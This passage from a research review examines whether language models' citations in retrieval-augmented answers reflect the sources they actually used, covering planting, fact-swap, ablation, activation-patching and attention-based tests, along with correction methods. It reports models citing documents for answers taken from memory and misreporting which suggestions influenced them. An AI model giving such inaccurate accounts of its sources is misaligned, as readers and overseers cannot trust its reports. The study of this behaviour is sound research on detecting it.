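| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
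| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Search-R1 and ReSearch didn't differ significantly from the base model on any dataset. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points, so smaller changes could have gone unnoticed. Seven points is a large change here, since a drop of that size would halve the rate on Natural Questions and is impossible on RAGTruth, where the rate starts at 2.9%.

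On Natural Questions, the 95% confidence interval for Search-R1 runs from 6.9 points better than the base model to 4.2 points worse. On RAGTruth, which had more cited sentences, it runs from 0.5 points better to 3.0 worse. Training on correct answers clearly didn't eliminate the behavior, but it could have reduced it by a third on some datasets.

R-Search had higher rates than the base model on all four datasets, but only the difference on RAGTruth was significant, at 3.0 points with an interval from 1.2 to 4.8. The evidence was weaker in other versions of the test. When the researchers planted words in passages from other questions, R-Search had higher rates on three datasets, but none of the differences was significant.

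Khan and Bhuyan plausibly attribute the lack of improvement to the reward, which doesn't depend on whether a citation identifies the passage behind a sentence. However, the agents were trained on search data as well as with reinforcement learning, and no comparison model was trained on search data alone. The unfamiliar format may also have affected the agents. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of QAMPARI questions, against 37% for the base model, so the rates being compared for the two models cover different sets of questions.

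One proposal is to add the planting test to the reward, so that a model loses reward when its citation follows the planted words. Whether that would help depends on why the citation follows them.

### Is the model just following instructions?

Khan and Bhuyan concede that a model told to answer from the passages might be following its instructions when it cites the altered one, because that passage does contain the words the researchers planted. If so, their proposed reward would penalize the model for following instructions.

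This objection is serious in the Joker example, where the altered cartoon summary mentions the Joker and ends with "Heath Ledger plays the", so a reader could piece together most of the answer from it. The objection also fits the higher rates for relevant passages, which come closer to stating the claim once the words are added. But matching on words alone would produce the same pattern, because a relevant passage already shares words with the question.

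Instruction-following explains the results for Command R+ better than those for Qwen. Command R+ could cite several documents, so it might reasonably have added one that contains the phrase. Qwen had to choose one, and in the Joker case it switched its citation from an article that plainly supports the answer to an unfinished sentence at the end of a plot summary, which the instructions didn't require. However, Khan and Bhuyan's prompt required a citation for every sentence, so a model that answered from memory had no accurate option. Repeating the test with a "from memory" label would show how much this affected the results.

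The model may have used the planted words in the second run, in which case the new citation would accurately report where the answer came from. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model produces its answer. Checking this assumption requires measurements inside the model.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest checking a sample of the cases by hand to see how often each reading applies, but they haven't done so. A more decisive experiment would plant "Heath Ledger plays the Joker" in one version and "It is false that Heath Ledger plays the Joker" in another, which keeps the words but changes the meaning. A model that cites text because it supports the answer should cite only the affirmative version, while one that matches words should cite both at similar rates. Researchers could also plant a paraphrase that shares few words with the answer, which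 only the first kind of model should cite.

These variations would show how the model chooses a citation, but not whether its answer came from memory.

### Swapping the fact in the passages

Abbas and colleagues tested whether a model's answer came from the passages or from its memory. They found a date or number that appeared in both the passages and the model's original answer, replaced it throughout the passages with a false value, and asked the question again. If the model gives the false value, it used the passages, and if it repeats the original value, it used its memory, because no passage still contains that value.

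This design avoids the objection that the model may only be following an instruction to answer from the passages. A model that repeats the original value and cites a passage for it can't be doing that, because the cited passage gives a different value. For example, when asked for the Seljuk Empire's start and end dates, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two passages, although the researchers had changed the date in the passages to 1866.

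Across six open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the classifiable answers came from memory. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% for the one with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, so model family mattered as well as size. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory had a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages.

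These rates partly measure how readily a model rejects a suspicious value. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years from the true one and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. A model may read a passage carefully and reject an absurd date, but it might have relied on the same passage if the date had been plausible. The smallest change therefore gives the best estimate of how often memory overrides the documents.

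In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model output the false value along with the value it had memorized and an objection that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. In an early version of their test, they changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a model could read the true date in a heading. Correcting this and excluding questions that themselves contained the value reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

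The citations of Khan and Bhuyan's base model, the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, followed planted words in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions. The two experiments are only roughly comparable because they used different questions, but the comparison suggests that a planted phrase can move a citation even when the model took its answer from the documents. A moved citation therefore shouldn't be read as proof that the answer came from memory.

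### Removing a source

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) measures how much the output changes when each document is removed. It also scores whether the answer is correct and whether the citations match the documents that a benchmark marks as evidence, two measurements that evaluations often conflate.

One test ran the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from more than one document. The model answered 53.53% of them correctly, and its citations had an average match score of 71.55%. The match score compares only document titles, so it doesn't show whether the cited document supports a particular statement.

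To measure the influence of a document, the system removes it and generates a new answer. Let *Δa* be the share of words that differ between the old and new answers, and *Δc* the share of citations that differ, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The influence score is:

$$\phi = 0.8\,\Delta a + 0.2\,\Delta c$$

The system labels a document influential if its score reaches both the median for that question and a minimum value. Comparing these labels with the citations shows which cited documents had little influence and which influential documents the model didn't cite.

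Faizan and Alharthi turned off the removal test for the full benchmark because it requires about eleven runs per question, so their evidence about influence comes from a single example. The model was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents marked as evidence. According to the removal scores, one of the cited documents had weak influence, while seven uncited documents were influential.

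The example is weaker than it seems. The average influence score was 0.97 out of a possible 1. If that average covers all ten documents, the lowest score was at least 0.7, so the "weak" document was weak only in comparison with the others. Removing almost any document changed nearly all the wording of the output, which suggests that the small model's text was unstable rather than that seven uncited documents supplied the answer.

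Conversely, a low score doesn't prove that a document had no effect. Faizan and Alharthi show that removing a document can make an answer less probable without changing its wording. ProvenAI usefully separates the three measurements, but it doesn't yet estimate how often citations and influence disagree.

### How redundant sources hide influence

The removal test also fails when another document repeats the fact in the cited one, as in the duplicated case in the first section. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected this problem with their own method, noting that the answer might not change until every document with the same information is removed.

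*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a fact needed to answer a question also appears outside the marked evidence in long documents with text, tables and charts. In one benchmark, this was true of 19.5% of the questions tested, often because a sentence repeated a value from a chart. In a second benchmark, which gives the model a list of retrieved excerpts, 28.1% of questions had an unmarked excerpt that supplied a required fact on its own.

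They then tested four models on questions with such copies. They covered the evidence with gray boxes or, for a text-only model, replaced it with a placeholder. The table gives the percentage of originally correct answers that stayed correct.

| Model | Marked evidence covered, copies visible | All known copies covered | Marked evidence covered, fact has no copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
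| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the marked evidence was covered, but not when every known copy was covered. A test that removed only one source would have wrongly suggested that these answers didn't depend on the document. Each of the four models had only 25 to 32 correct answers, but the effect was large in all of them. Some answers stayed correct even with every known copy covered because the value was still visible in a figure or logo, which made the measured effect smaller.

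Covering every copy of a fact shows that the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model used. If documents A and B both state the fact, deleting A, B or both gives the same results whichever one the model used, so deletion can't show whether a citation to A is faithful. Averaging over many random deletions doesn't solve this. When Yuan and colleagues applied Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method to the text-only model, the marked passage scored about a third as high when the fact had copies as when it had none, because the score was split among the copies.

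Memory can act as another copy that the experimenter can't remove. Abbas and colleagues used their swap results to check whether removal scores could be used to tell if an answer came from memory or from the passages. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen answer of one kind above a randomly chosen answer of the other, where 0.5 is chance. Removing one passage at a time gave values from 0.541 to 0.667 across the six models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method gave 0.507 on the one model they tried.

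### Newer and larger models

The planting experiments used two models from 2024 and three search agents from 2025 that other researchers had trained from one of those models. Abbas and colleagues ran their swap test on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Larger models answered from memory more often, but this trend may not continue in much larger models, especially since the largest Qwen model often pointed out the conflict.

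In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven frontier models with suggestions from users instead of retrieved passages. Each model had to end its answer by stating what outside information it had relied on. The researchers then removed the suggestion and asked the question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had given the suggested answer with it but gave that answer at most once without it, and as not influential if the model gave that answer at least three times without it.

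Nine of the eleven models acknowledged influential suggestions only 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5.5 acknowledged 55% of them but also credited 23% of the suggestions that hadn't influenced its answer. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71% of the influential suggestions and wrongly credited 65% of the non-influential ones. Averaging each model's accuracy on the two kinds of suggestion gives scores from 0.50 to 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50. Newer models can still misreport what their answers depended on, though a user's suggestion may affect them differently than a document does.

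"Faithfulness" scores for newer models can also measure support alone. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports a citation faithfulness score of 0.417 for GPT-5.5 on scientific questions, and 0.758 for a system that corrects citations after generation. The score measures whether the cited context supports the answer. A low score can indicate that information came from elsewhere, because the context doesn't contain it. But a model can score high without having used the context, so the corrected citations could support the answers better without being any more faithful.

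## Measurements inside the model as it cites

Tests that change the documents compare only inputs and outputs, so they can't show whether one computation produced both the answer and its citation. With an open model, researchers can record its internal activity and overwrite parts of it to see what the citation depends on.

### How activation patching works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. The model's layers update these numbers in turn, each in two steps. Attention heads first bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. The numbers these components produce on a particular text are called their activations.

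Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's activations with the saved ones.
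3. Measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat with other components.

If patching a component moves the output towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Patching a component that only detects English has no effect, because both prompts are in English. Patching therefore finds only components that respond to a difference between the two prompts.

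The direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Denoising means copying activations from a run that shows a behavior into one that doesn't, to test whether they are enough to restore it. Noising means copying in the opposite direction, to test whether the original activations were necessary. If a behavior requires both of two components, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it.

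### Patching the decision to cite

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss applied patching to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took short factual questions from the PopQA dataset and ran each one twice. One run included a document with the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the other an irrelevant fact of the same form. They instructed the model to cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. The prompt also supplied the start of the answer, "The capital of Uganda is".

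After naming the city, the model can open a bracket to start a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers compared the logits of these two tokens, which are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Let *D* be the bracket's logit minus the full stop's. The normalized score for a patch is:

$$\text{score}=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{irrelevant}}}{D_{\text{relevant}}-D_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

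Suppose *D* is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. The bracket is then about 55 times as probable as the full stop in the first run, and the full stop is about 7 times as probable as the bracket in the second. A denoising patch that raises *D* from −2 to 1 scores 3/6, or 0.5, so it restores half of the difference. A noising patch that lowers *D* from 4 to −1 scores 1/6, so it removes 83% of the difference.

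The analysis used only examples that shared one sentence template and in which the two runs clearly favored opposite tokens. The results are therefore better evidence of how the model decides in clear cases than in borderline ones.

### From a matching name to a citation

In the first step of the process van Dort and Heuss describe, a first-layer MLP adds information to "Uganda" where it appears in the document, and the model carries this information forward to "Uganda" in the question. Patching the activity at that word in the question could restore or break the citation, even though the question's wording was identical in both runs. The researchers interpret this activity as a flag that the document and the question mention the same thing. Such matching might also help explain why a few planted words can attract a citation, as in Khan and Bhuyan's experiment.

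Many heads and MLPs in layers 10 to 20 then contribute. Noising head 8 in layer 15 alone removed more than 60% of the citation behavior, whereas denoising one head typically restored only 10% to 30%. This asymmetry would be expected if a citation requires several conditions at once. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the middle layers check those conditions, but their patches show only which components matter, not how they connect. Path patching, which lets a patch affect only one chosen later component, could test the connections.

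The signals combine at the last token of the answer. There, head 13 in layer 24 and several MLPs raise the bracket's logit relative to the full stop's. This could make a citation more likely or the end of the sentence less likely, and *D* doesn't always show which. For example, a component that prepares the model to continue with "and its largest city" would also raise *D*. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately.

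### Turning citation up and down

To test whether these components control citation, van Dort and Heuss scaled the components' outputs. Multiplying the outputs of components that favored citation by 1.2 restored over 90% of the missing citations to relevant documents and hardly affected the answers. Multiplying the outputs of the necessary components by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. With only 13 cases, the true removal rate could plausibly lie between about 42% and 87%.

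Across all of PopQA, however, strengthening the components produced more correct citations and slightly more spurious ones, while weakening them reduced both. The intervention thus largely changes how readily the model cites. It doesn't make citations more faithful, because a restored citation can accompany an answer that the model took from memory.

Strengthening the same components worked much less well on HotpotQA, where the model has several documents and must cite all the ones it needs and no others. Strengthening them by 1.2 raised the share of the 6,808 questions with strictly correct citations from 0.1% to 2.4%. At 1.3, the number of questions with both a correct answer and strictly correct citations rose from 4 to 124. These figures are somewhat too low because some outputs were marked wrong only for their format, such as writing "from Document 1".

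A likely reason for the poor transfer is that the patching experiment never required the model to choose between documents. Each prompt contained only one document, and *D* measures only whether a citation begins. Post-rationalization in ordinary RAG systems also involves choosing which document to cite.

### Does citing run separately from answering?

Van Dort and Heuss infer that a separate heuristic process, running in parallel with answering, can produce the citation. They reason that if the model cited a document because it had used it, the model's internal representation of the answer should be central to the decision to cite, but the answer token was not among the most decisive sites.

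The patching results are weak evidence for that. Van Dort and Heuss place the final stage of the decision at the answer's last token and describe a correct answer token as necessary for citation. A site can be part of the process even if it ranks below others. The answer token may also rank low because of the comparison itself. If Llama writes "Kampala" in both runs, replacing one representation of "Kampala" with the other leaves the answer unchanged, so patching would miss a check on the answer even if the citation depended on it.

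The paired documents also differ in two ways. The relevant one names Uganda and states its capital, while the irrelevant one does neither. The model may be responding to the name, to the answer, or to both. A document that says "Uganda exports coffee" would distinguish these possibilities. If matching the name is enough, the model should cite that document after answering "Kampala", even though it doesn't support the answer.

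Even if the model relies on matching names to cite, it may use the same match to find the answer. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) found that a model answering from retrieved text first determines whether the text is relevant and then prepares to copy from it. Answering and citing could share that first step. The HotpotQA results also hint at some overlap, because strengthening components chosen only for their effect on citation raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%. But the intervention may simply have changed the wording of the answers, making them more likely to match the reference.

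Van Dort and Heuss acknowledge that they studied one 8-billion-parameter model with one document at a time, and that they didn't map the components that produce the answer. Supplying the start of the answer also removes any decision the model would normally make before that point. The swap test by Abbas and colleagues is better evidence that the documents a model cites can differ from the ones it uses, but it doesn't show whether citing and using a document depend on separate components.

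A direct test would disable the model's retrieval of the answer and check whether it still cites the source. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (2025) sorts attention heads into those that retrieve information from the prompt and those that draw on memory. An experimenter could give Llama a document that wrongly names Gulu as Uganda's capital, then disable the heads that retrieve the answer from it. If the model switched from "Gulu" to "Kampala" but still cited the document, the citation would not depend on retrieving the answer from it. If the citation also disappeared, retrieving the answer and citing the document would probably share components.

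### Reading citations from one attention head

*Reading Citations from Attention* (2026), an anonymous conference submission, records one attention head's weights while the model writes a normal answer, then converts them into citations. The method doesn't ask the model for citations, and they can't affect the answer because the system computes them afterwards.

To choose the head, the researchers had each model answer questions about 200 long documents, half in English and half in Chinese. A separate sentence encoder, BGE-M3, compared each clause of the answer with the evidence sentences and picked the one closest in meaning. A head scored well if its strongest attention fell on that sentence while the model wrote the clause. It lost points for concentrating on a single sentence when no evidence sentence was similar enough to the clause. The method keeps only the highest-scoring head, which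 is head 18 in layer 13 for Llama-3.1-8B.

When the model answers a new question, the system averages that head's attention over the tokens of each clause and adds up the attention within each source sentence. Let *A<sub>ij</sub>* be the share of attention from clause *i* that goes to sentence *j*, *M* the number of source sentences, and *H<sub>i</sub>* the entropy of the shares, which is higher when attention is more spread out. The confidence score is:

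$$\psi_{ij}=A_{ij}-\frac{H_i}{\log M}$$

The system cites a source sentence if its score is above −0.7 and its share is more than half of the largest share. If four source sentences have shares of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, the first scores 0.70 − 0.63 = 0.07 and is cited. If all four have a share of 0.25, each scores 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, so the clause gets no citation.

On LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions about long documents, the method reached citation F1 scores of 82.7 to 86.4 with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers also used BGE-M3 to match clauses from three of these models' answers directly to source sentences, which gave scores of only 65.8 to 68.0. The head's attention therefore adds a good deal beyond the similarity measure they used to select it. They tuned the thresholds for both methods on 50 examples from the benchmark, but that is unlikely to explain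 so large a gap.

### Why a high score doesn't establish faithfulness

The F1 score is based on GPT-4o's judgments of whether the cited sentences together support each statement and whether each cited sentence is relevant to it. GPT-4o does not judge whether the model used those sentences to produce the statement. The choice of attention head has the same limitation, since it favors heads that attend to sentences resembling the answer. If a model answers "Berlin" from memory while the chosen head attends to the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", the method will cite that sentence and score well.

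Attention weights also show only where a head attends, and the information it picks up may have little effect on the output. The answer could instead come from the other 1,023 heads in Llama-3.1-8B or from facts stored in the weights. *Reading Citations from Attention* cites earlier work in which removing a group of "retrieval heads" impaired recall from long texts, but it selects its own head with a different test and doesn't report what happens when that head is disabled. Its limitations section doesn't address this gap, because it discusses a different project on merging fine-tuned models.

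One of the paper's examples shows the risk of reading too much into attention. The model is asked when the arena that hosted a hockey all-star game was completed, and it answers that the game took place at the Office Depot Center, "which was completed in 1998". The model cites a sentence about the arena's names and location, whereas the attention method selects a sentence saying that the game took place there. The researchers conclude that the model had attended to the correct evidence. But neither sentence, as quoted, gives the completion date, so the model could have taken 1998 from another sentence or from memory.

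Measurements of several internal signals can have the same problem. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect bad citations from four scores recorded as a Llama model writes the citation number. The best classifier reached an AUC of 0.737, where 0.5 is chance, but its training labels came from a larger model's judgments of whether the cited document supported the sentence. Correct citations tended to come with larger MLP updates, which the researchers interpret as the model's memory corroborating the document. The same pattern could appear if a model more easily chooses a supporting document for something it already knows, which is how correct post-rationalized citations arise. The size of an MLP's update is also an uncertain measure of memory, because MLPs process information from the documents too.

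### The missing ablation test

One could test faithfulness by deleting the sentences that the head selects and measuring how much the probability of the model's original statement falls. This is the comprehensiveness measure from the first section. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses a logarithmic version of it to evaluate attribution methods.

For the single-head method, researchers should compare this drop with the drops from deleting the same number of sentences chosen at random or by BGE-M3. The comparison with BGE-M3 matters more, because if deleting the head's sentences caused no larger a drop than deleting BGE-M3's, the head's attention would add no evidence about which sentences the model uses beyond what similarity of meaning already provides.

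Disabling the head would instead test whether the answer depends on what the head reads. This test also needs a baseline, since disabling any part of a model may do some damage. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) used randomly chosen heads as its baseline. On the task of identifying which of two claims had more supporting reports, disabling eight selected heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, while disabling random sets of eight from the same layers lowered it by 0.8. A head that fails this test could still be useful, because its attention might track the sentences that other heads use. It would then have to pass the deletion test to count as a guide to what the answer is based on.

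Ablation could also replace semantic similarity for choosing heads. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give every head a weight and train the weights to predict how the output's probability changes when parts of the input are removed. Their method matched the accuracy of methods that run many deletions for every answer, with much less computation. Choosing by correlation is less reliable. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026), a correlational ranking and an ablation identified the same neuron as responsible in only one of five models.

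Deletion would still miss facts that appear elsewhere in the documents or in the model's memory. Researchers could reduce the problem with memory by putting false values into the documents, as in the swap test. The head should point to a sentence containing the false value if the model repeats it. When the model gives the true value from memory instead, a faithful method should cite nothing for it, even if the altered sentence closely resembles the answer.

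## Experiments that re-rank, remove or correct citations

Most systems that correct citations compare texts to check whether a passage supports a statement. This takes little compute and works with any model, but it doesn't show whether the model used the passage. A few systems instead remove passages and measure how the model's own probabilities change. Systems also differ in whether they alter the choice of answer, its wording, its citations or the set of statements it contains.

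### Choosing among whole answers

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, which DeepMind built from a language model with 280 billion parameters. GopherCite answers a question and then copies a supporting quote word for word from a web page. The system retrieves pages through Google Search, shows the model one page at a time and samples up to 64 answers with quotes. A smaller reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring answer with its quote.

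Human raters counted a response as good if the answer was plausible and the quote was enough to verify it. Choosing the highest-scoring of 64 responses raised the share of good ones from 50.4% to 80.0% on 115 factual questions, and from 36.4% to 57.9% on 121 questions that called for longer explanations. When the system replied "I don't know" to the 30% of factual questions whose responses scored lowest, more than 90% of its remaining responses were good.

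Ranking whole answers never separates an answer from the quote that the model wrote for it. Since the model saw only one page per sample, no other page could have been the basis of that answer. Memory still could have been, and the model writes the quote second:

$$P(\text{answer},\text{quote}\mid \text{question},\text{page})=P(\text{answer}\mid \text{question},\text{page})\times P(\text{quote}\mid \text{answer},\text{question},\text{page})$$

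The second factor lets the model pick a quote to fit what it has just written. The reward model can't detect this, because its input contains only the question, the answer and the quote. Menick and colleagues say that they don't try to guarantee that the quote describes why the model made the claim.

### Rewriting the answer to fit the evidence

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, start from a finished text and look for evidence afterwards. Their system works in four steps:

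1. A language model writes questions that cover the claims in the text.
2. Google Search returns pages for each question, and a relevance model picks the best short snippet.
3. The language model checks whether the text and the snippet imply the same answer to the question.
4. If they disagree, the language model edits the text to match the snippet and changes as little else as possible.

The reader receives the revised text with up to five snippets. For answers that Google's PaLM model had written to factual questions, the share of sentences that annotators judged fully supported rose from 35.4% to 43.4%, and 90% of the revisions preserved the original intent. An older editor reached 48.3% support but preserved the intent of only 16% of the texts. Gao and colleagues measure both support and intent because an editor could achieve full support by replacing any answer with the text of a retrieved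 page.

RARR searches for snippets after the first model has written the text, so the snippets had no influence on it. If RARR leaves a sentence unchanged, the snippet only corroborates what the first model wrote. An edited sentence combines the first model's writing with information from the search. In one case, the text credited the song "If She Knew What She Wants" to Henry Roth, and RARR changed the name to Jules Shear after finding a page about the song. The reader can't tell that only the new name came from that page.

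Editing a rationale can also break its logic. In one example, the rationale was that Homer Simpson has five fingers and therefore needs only one hand to count to five. RARR found a page that gives the number as four, corrected the premise and left the conclusion unchanged. The premise now has a source, but the conclusion no longer follows from it, and the rationale no longer shows how the original model reached its answer.

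How a system searches also affects whether it finds contrary evidence. One example is the sentence "Georgia is called the Peach State, but California actually produces the most peaches". A search for the sentence itself found an article that repeated the claim, while a search for "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article saying that South Carolina had overtaken California. Gao and colleagues describe the first result as a risk of confirmation bias. Researchers are still working on revision after generation, and *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) uses RARR as a baseline.

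### Keeping the answer and replacing its citations

*CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) changes only the citations. The method, developed at Amazon for a commercial RAG system, splits an answer into statements at its citation markers, then scores every retrieved document against each statement. If a statement originally had two citations, it now cites the two highest-scoring documents.

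The researchers tried five ways of computing the score on answers from a model they call Model C. The changes below are relative to Model C without correction.

| How the method scores a document | Accuracy | Facts correctly cited | Seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words shared with the statement | +12.7% | +12.0% | 0.014 |
| Shared words (weight 0.8) plus the document's relevance to the question (0.2) | +15.5% | +13.6% | 0.015 |
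| BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context | +2.6% | +3.2% | 0.389 |
| BERTScore after training on supporting and non-supporting documents | +15.8% | +13.7% | 0.389 |
| A language model names the best document | +1.9% | +7.0% | 1.586 |

The times are 90th percentiles, so most statements took less time. Counting shared words did nearly as well as the trained method in a fraction of the time.

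Two human auditors who knew the subject spent two and a half days on each method, checking answers to 50 questions. An answer counted as accurate only if it passed tests of relevance, completeness and support from the cited sources, with at most one invented fact. The sample is small. Another model scored 21% above Model C's baseline on the same questions, so the baseline was at most 41 correct answers, and a gain of 15.8% is at most six or seven more.

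Correction can also make citations worse. A newer model that cited well scored 21% above Model C's baseline without any correction. Correcting its citations by matching shared words and relevance cut that lead to 10.5% and lowered the share of correctly cited facts. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that each model needs its own correction method.

They also report that about 80% of the unverifiable facts in Model C's answers were citation errors rather than inventions, and describe these errors as failures to cite the reference from which the model had generated the fact. The audit doesn't establish that the model generated these facts from a reference, because it classed a fact as wrongly cited if any retrieved document contained it. The model could have remembered a fact that a retrieved document also happened to contain.

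CiteFix can't indicate that a statement came from the model's memory, because a statement that had one citation before correction always has one afterwards. The score it gives a passage also doesn't depend on which model wrote the statement. A matcher that counts shared words may be easier to mislead than a model that chooses its own citations, since planted words like those in Khan and Bhuyan's experiment would directly raise a passage's score.

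### Deleting statements that fail an entailment test

*VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses an entailment model to decide which statements to keep. The language model first answers from all the retrieved passages, with citations, and the system deletes every statement that its cited passages don't entail. The language model then answers the question again from each useful passage separately. The entailment model checks these statements too, and the system labels those that pass with the number of their passage. Finally, the language model merges the statements kept from both rounds into one answer.

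The researchers removed one part at a time, using Llama-3-8B on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. Answer correctness is the percentage of expected short answers that appear in the output.

| Version | Answer correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 41.63 | 77.73 |
| Without the first answer | 39.24 | 73.55 |
| Without the passage-by-passage answers | 38.57 | 75.43 |
| Without the entailment filter | 41.59 | 68.91 |
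| Ordinary prompting for an answer with citations | 38.41 | 69.48 |

Removing the filter lowered citation F1 by nearly nine points, to no better than with ordinary prompting, but hardly changed answer correctness. The filter therefore discarded few correct answers that didn't also appear in the rest of the text. It is less clear whether the filter discarded false statements, because the correctness score doesn't rise when a false statement is left out. Citation F1 is itself computed from entailment judgments, which favors a filter built on an entailment model.

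In the passage-by-passage step, the model has only one passage in its input, so a statement labelled "3" can come only from passage 3 or the model's memory. The final merging step weakens this guarantee, because the model receives all the passages again and may reword the statements it merges.

### Scoring citations by ablation

A support score needs only the finished text and the documents. *SelfCite*, presented at the ICML conference in 2025, takes its signal from the model that wrote the answer. It keeps each statement fixed, samples ten alternative citations for it, and scores each one by ablation. If *r* is the statement, *C* the full context and *E* the cited sentences, the score has two parts:

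$$\text{drop}=\log p(r\mid C)-\log p(r\mid C\setminus E)$$

$$\text{hold}=\log p(r\mid E)-\log p(r\mid C)$$

These scores are similar to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but with the sign of sufficiency reversed so that higher is better. The system adds the two scores and keeps the citation with the highest total.

Suppose a model writes "The bridge opened in 1932 and cost £4 million". One sentence of the source gives the date and another gives the cost. With the full context, the statement has a probability of 0.40. This probability and those below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

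| Candidate citation | Probability without cited sentences | Probability with only cited sentences | Drop | Hold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 0.05 | 0.36 | 2.08 | −0.11 | 1.97 |
| Both, plus an irrelevant one | 0.05 | 0.34 | 2.08 | −0.16 | 1.92 |
| Only the date | 0.10 | 0.14 | 1.39 | −1.05 | 0.34 |
| Only an irrelevant sentence | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.00 | −3.00 | −3.00 |

The first candidate scores highest. The candidate that cites only the sentence with the date scores poorly, mainly on the second part of the score, because the model can't produce the cost from that sentence. The penalty for adding an irrelevant sentence is small, so the researchers exclude candidates that cite more than 384 tokens, except those that cite a single sentence.

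Real scores can be close as well. In a summary of a government report on data privacy, the winning citation scored 0.578. The model's first citation scored 0.547, although it missed one needed sentence and included an irrelevant one.

The main experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had already trained to cite individual sentences. The ten samples yielded about five distinct candidates per statement. On LongBench-Cite, choosing among them by ablation score raised citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model to prefer the selected citations over its original ones gave 77.9 without any sampling. Combining this training with selection raised F1 to 79.1, a total gain of 5.3 points.

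Part of that gain could have come from citing more text, since the selected citations were longer. The researchers tested this on HotpotQA by choosing from the same candidates in different ways.

| Rule for choosing | Citation precision | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 77.9 | 64.1 |
| Most probable citation | 75.5 | 63.4 |
| Longest citation | 73.6 | 65.1 |
| Drop only | 78.1 | 66.6 |
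| Hold only | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| Drop plus hold | 81.0 | 68.8 |

Choosing the longest citation gave only a small gain and made precision worse, so length doesn't explain the result. Length was a bigger problem in training, where the model learned to cite more text if the preferred citations were longer than the rejected ones, and its F1 fell to 60.5. Padding the shorter citations with nearby sentences solved this.

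Selection does not change the wording of the answer. But the model wrote each later statement with the original citations in its context, so the published answer contains citations that were not in that context.

### Estimating influence from random ablations

SelfCite can choose only among citations that the model proposes. ContextCite, the 2024 method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, scores every sentence in the context without asking the model for a citation. It removes each sentence with probability one half, records the probability *p* of the fixed statement, and repeats this with at least 32 random selections. It then fits a linear model:

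$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}\approx b+w_1v_1+w_2v_2+\cdots+w_dv_d$$

Here *v<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if sentence *j* was present and 0 if it was absent. The weight *w<sub>j</sub>* is the sentence's influence score, an estimate of how much the sentence raised the log-odds of the statement. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero, on the assumption that a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

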